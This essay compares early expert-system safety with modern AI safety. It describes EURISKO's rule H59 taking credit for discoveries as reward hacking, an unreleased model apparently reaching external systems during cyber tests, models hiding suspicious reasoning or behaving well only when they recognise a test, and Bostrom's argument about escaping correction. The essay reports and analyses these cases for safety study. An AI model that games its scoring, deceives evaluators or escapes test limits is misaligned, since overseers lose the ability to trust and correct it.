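Stating the intended use is another difficulty in making a safety case for a general model. MYCIN had one use, and its builders could describe the physician, the patient and the infection. A general model may help with both tax returns and chemistry experiments. A developer can argue that the model is safe for each use separately, but then needs a way to keep people to the uses the argument covers.

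### Reading the machine's reasons

Michie wanted designers to keep a program inside the "human window" from the beginning, so that it worked with concepts a person could follow. Interpretability researchers have a similar aim when they try to find out what the numbers inside a trained model represent and how they produce its answers. Most of their work, however, begins with a model that is already far outside that window.

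Later AI models are much larger than expert systems. A person who spent a minute on each of the 570 rules that KB-Reducer checked would finish in under ten hours. Reading a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at one number a second for eight hours a day, would take about 9,500 years, and the reader would still not know what the numbers meant. Researchers therefore need programs to look for patterns in the numbers, and evidence that those patterns are the ones that matter.

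Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can be as useful as MYCIN's list of rules to a person looking for a mistake. MYCIN's list was a record of the calculation, so if an engineer deleted the only rule that called for a spinal fluid test, MYCIN stopped recommending the test. A language model, however, generates its written reasoning by the same learned process that generates its answer, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers can change a step in the text and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step may not have affected the original answer.

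Bell's complaint that explanations omitted what a program had not used therefore applies more strongly to learned models. A user of MYCIN could at least trust that the rules on the screen had produced the advice. Training can also make the problem worse, because a model penalised for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn to make its reasoning look innocent without changing what it does. Nicholls worried that an orderly display would reassure people who could not judge it, but a learned model's display might reassure experts as well.

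Shapiro's chess rules are a more hopeful precedent. They show that rules learned from examples can stay readable if someone first divides a small, well-understood task into parts. It is much less clear how to divide a task such as conversation, for which no expert has a list of parts.

### Unfamiliar inputs

McCarthy illustrated brittleness with MYCIN, which advised giving a cholera patient antibiotics and nothing else. The corresponding problem in machine learning is distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues wrote that most machine learning systems had an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which they were sure to perform well only if training and test inputs came from the same distribution, which is hard to check and rare in practice. Speech recognition systems of the time, for example, were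 usually overconfident when they misheard accented or noisy speech.

The danger in both cases is a wrong answer without a warning. A learned model can have far wider knowledge than an expert system. One trained on medical textbooks has probably learned that a cholera patient's fluids should be replaced, so it may not fail on McCarthy's example. But other failures of this kind are harder to find. McCarthy could inspect the list of things MYCIN represented and see that death was not on it. A learned model has no comparable list, so testers have to find its limits mainly by trying inputs.

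Expert systems also had a crude protection that learned models lack. MYCIN had a fixed vocabulary, so it returned an error message when a user entered the name of a bacterium outside that vocabulary. A language model accepts almost any text and produces some kind of answer, which makes it more useful but means developers have to build a substitute for the automatic warning.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses several ways to handle inputs unlike the training data. A model might estimate its own errors on new data and ask a person for help when the estimate is high. This suits a medical advice system better than a vehicle that must brake within half a second. For urgent decisions, the system could switch to a cautious policy known to be safe, though Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined such policies with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also suggested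 training on several different kinds of data and testing on data very different from all of them. This is sensible, but like Rushby's small changes to test cases, it can reveal only weaknesses that the testers' inputs happen to trigger.

### Actions that nobody authorised

The Boden working party and Parnas warned about computers that acted before a person could intervene. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguished systems that only give recommendations, which usually have limited potential for harm, from those that control industrial processes directly. Weld and Etzioni predicted in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

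By 2026, companies were testing highly capable agents while still working out those means. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal tests of the model's ability to attack computers. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly and tightening their network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

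The older warnings partly apply to agents. An agent can act faster than people can supervise it, so the developer has to limit in advance what the agent can do. The safety bag and Harper's advice to isolate AI behind conventional components follow the same principle.

The Boden report was mostly about authority that people had deliberately given to computers. A government chooses whether to let a computer launch missiles, and critics can urge it not to. In the incident that eWeek reported, the model went outside the limits set for the test. Refusing to put the model in charge of anything would not have prevented this. Weld and Etzioni's example of the deleted documents is closer to this incident, because the user had chosen the goal but had not approved the means.

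Advanced AI systems can also cause harm earlier, before their release. Parnas objected that nobody could test missile defence realistically before a war. A realistic test of an AI agent that can use a network can itself do harm, while an unrealistic test gives less evidence of how the agent will behave after release. A safety case for such a system therefore has to cover its training and testing as well as its use.

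### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

Most expert systems contained only rules that people had written or approved, but Doug Lenat's research program EURISKO also invented its own. It came from the same circle as MYCIN, and Lenat thanked Buchanan and Feigenbaum for their comments on the work. *Nature of Heuristics III* (Lenat, 1983) describes how EURISKO looked for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, that would help it find more.

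EURISKO kept a record for every concept and rule, which listed its creator and a score between 0 and 1,000 for how useful it had been. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts that the creator was at first always Lenat, but as the program ran, more and more records listed the rule that had produced the concept. A rule that helped to make valuable discoveries could therefore earn a higher score, and EURISKO could use the scores to choose what to spend more time on.

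One of the first rules that EURISKO invented, H59, soon reached a worth score of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing.

This was difficult to fix because EURISKO's rules could modify its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it. Another rule EURISKO invented was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that rule was one of the first it deleted.

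Lenat reported both incidents as "bugs", in quotation marks. His eight conclusions in that paper are about which subjects suit automated discovery and how to represent them, not safety. Later writers on AI safety used H59 as an example of what Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei and colleagues did not cite Lenat, so their paper is another case of resemblance without documented influence.

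EURISKO produced many rules and gave high scores to some of them, so a rule like H59 that assigned itself credit did well. This did not require the program to have any idea of Lenat's beliefs or of what the score was for, so H59 is not evidence that EURISKO deceived anyone on purpose. That makes the example more useful, because it shows that a system can corrupt its own evaluation without being especially intelligent.

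### A fleet of strange ships

EURISKO had also been used to design the winning fleet in a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered with small weapons.

Part of EURISKO's success came from loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet.

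Lenat did not mind the loopholes because his aim was to win the tournament, and he thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it. Human designers borrowed ideas from real warfare, while the program explored whatever the rules allowed. Much the same kind of search found loopholes in the game's rules, which counted as a success, and in EURISKO's own scoring, which was a fault. A developer cannot easily train a system to find useful loopholes in a task without some risk that it will also exploit loopholes in its scoring.

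Lenat was closely involved throughout. He reviewed the program's results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory. The score of 999 also gave him reason to inspect H59, which was readable enough for him to understand once he watched it. With a learned model, an inflated score might look like ordinary good performance, and there would be no single rule to read.

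### What the early work hardly covered

The critics of expert systems had little reason to consider learned goals. An engineer gave MYCIN the goal of recommending a treatment, and a bad rule could make it pursue that goal badly but could not give it a different one. Training specifies goals less exactly. Suppose a developer rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no mess. The robot could learn to clean, or to cover the mess or its camera. If it cannot reach the camera during training, the rewards will fit both lessons, and the developer may not find out which one the robot learned until it can reach the camera.

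Early writers on expert system safety also assumed that a program would behave the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Rushby thought testing might miss failures because testers chose easy cases, but he did not suggest that a program might detect the test. This possibility undermines the rule that n tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Suppose a model does something harmful in one real case in 100 but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises all of 3,000 tests, they will show no failures, and the rule will give an upper limit of about one in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident. Developers need better evidence, such as tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

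Expert systems stayed the same until people changed them, though this maintenance was expensive and could produce poor results. A program that improves itself, or helps to build its successor, can make earlier evidence out of date without anyone deciding to change anything. R1's developers lost much of the value of their 50 test orders because they corrected the program between rounds. A self-improving system would have this problem continually, and its successor might also be better at finding weaknesses in the tests.

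EURISKO had all three features on a small scale. Its rules acquired scores nobody intended, one rule misled the person evaluating it, and the program altered itself. So researchers in the 1980s had access to these ideas, at least as curiosities. Almost no working expert system had these abilities, so it was reasonable for people concerned about hospitals and power stations to focus on wrong doses and missed faults.

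### Old engineering or a new problem

Dobbe thinks AI safety should build on what engineers already know. He criticises Amodei and colleagues for concentrating on the technical parts of an AI system, such as its data and objective, and neglecting how people use it. His first lesson from Leveson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a program that predicts crime could pass a technical test of fairness, and officers could still use it to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already policed too heavily. If the developers trained the next version on those arrests, the bias would return through the data.

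*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases to find what the original framework missed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also treats AI safety as a continuation of older safety work, and cites the 2016 paper alongside studies of aviation, hospital care and system safety.

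Dobbe's main tool is a process model, which treats whatever makes the decisions as a controller and sets four conditions for safe control. He applies it to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification:

| Condition | What the controller needs | What happened in the Dutch case |
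|---|---|---|
| Goal | Objectives and safety limits | The system had no safeguards against false accusations |
| Action | A way to affect the situation | It informed decisions about families |
| Observability | Accurate information about the situation | It used illegitimate inputs |
| Model | An adequate picture of how the situation works | It took no account of the harm to families |

Safety limits on such a system would have included a proper way for families to contest an accusation. The Boden working party had warned in 1989 that people might not share the values behind decisions about them, and this case supports that warning. Dobbe also describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry. US investigators found that the car's design had permitted the driver's "overreliance on the automation". Earlier ideas explain much about these harms, which have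 already happened, and this is a strong argument for continuity between the earlier and later concerns.

Bostrom's case for a new problem rests on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. The seminar outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets out its main steps. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's abilities do not determine its final goals, so a very intelligent machine could pursue almost anything. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with many different goals would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control. He concludes that human extinction is a plausible default result of an explosion in machine intelligence.

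The conclusion needs all of these steps. Orthogonality shows only that dangerous goals are possible, not how often training would produce them. The claim about power depends on how far the system surpasses people and other machines. A critic can accept the first two theses and reject the last. But the argument identifies a risk that a system could work out how to escape correction, which cannot be tested by studying accidents with benefit systems because none of those systems could do this.

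Russell bases a similar concern on the ordinary AI practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and trying to make the machine better at achieving it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine may do more damage. Builders of expert systems, by contrast, could usually expect better rules to make the advice safer. Amodei and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They thought discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and preferred problems that researchers could study in existing systems, but they expected those problems to grow as systems became more capable and independent.

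H59 partly supports each side. Lenat fixed the problem with ordinary engineering, separating the code that kept the scores from the rules being scored. But the fault came from the program's own search for better rules, and checking each component's reliability would not have been an obvious way to find it. Dobbe's four conditions can describe the fault as a failure of observability, because Lenat's information about H59 was false. They do not explain how to get true information from a system whose training has rewarded it for giving a false impression. Isolation can limit the damage in the meantime, but it becomes less reliable as the system gets better at finding ways out.
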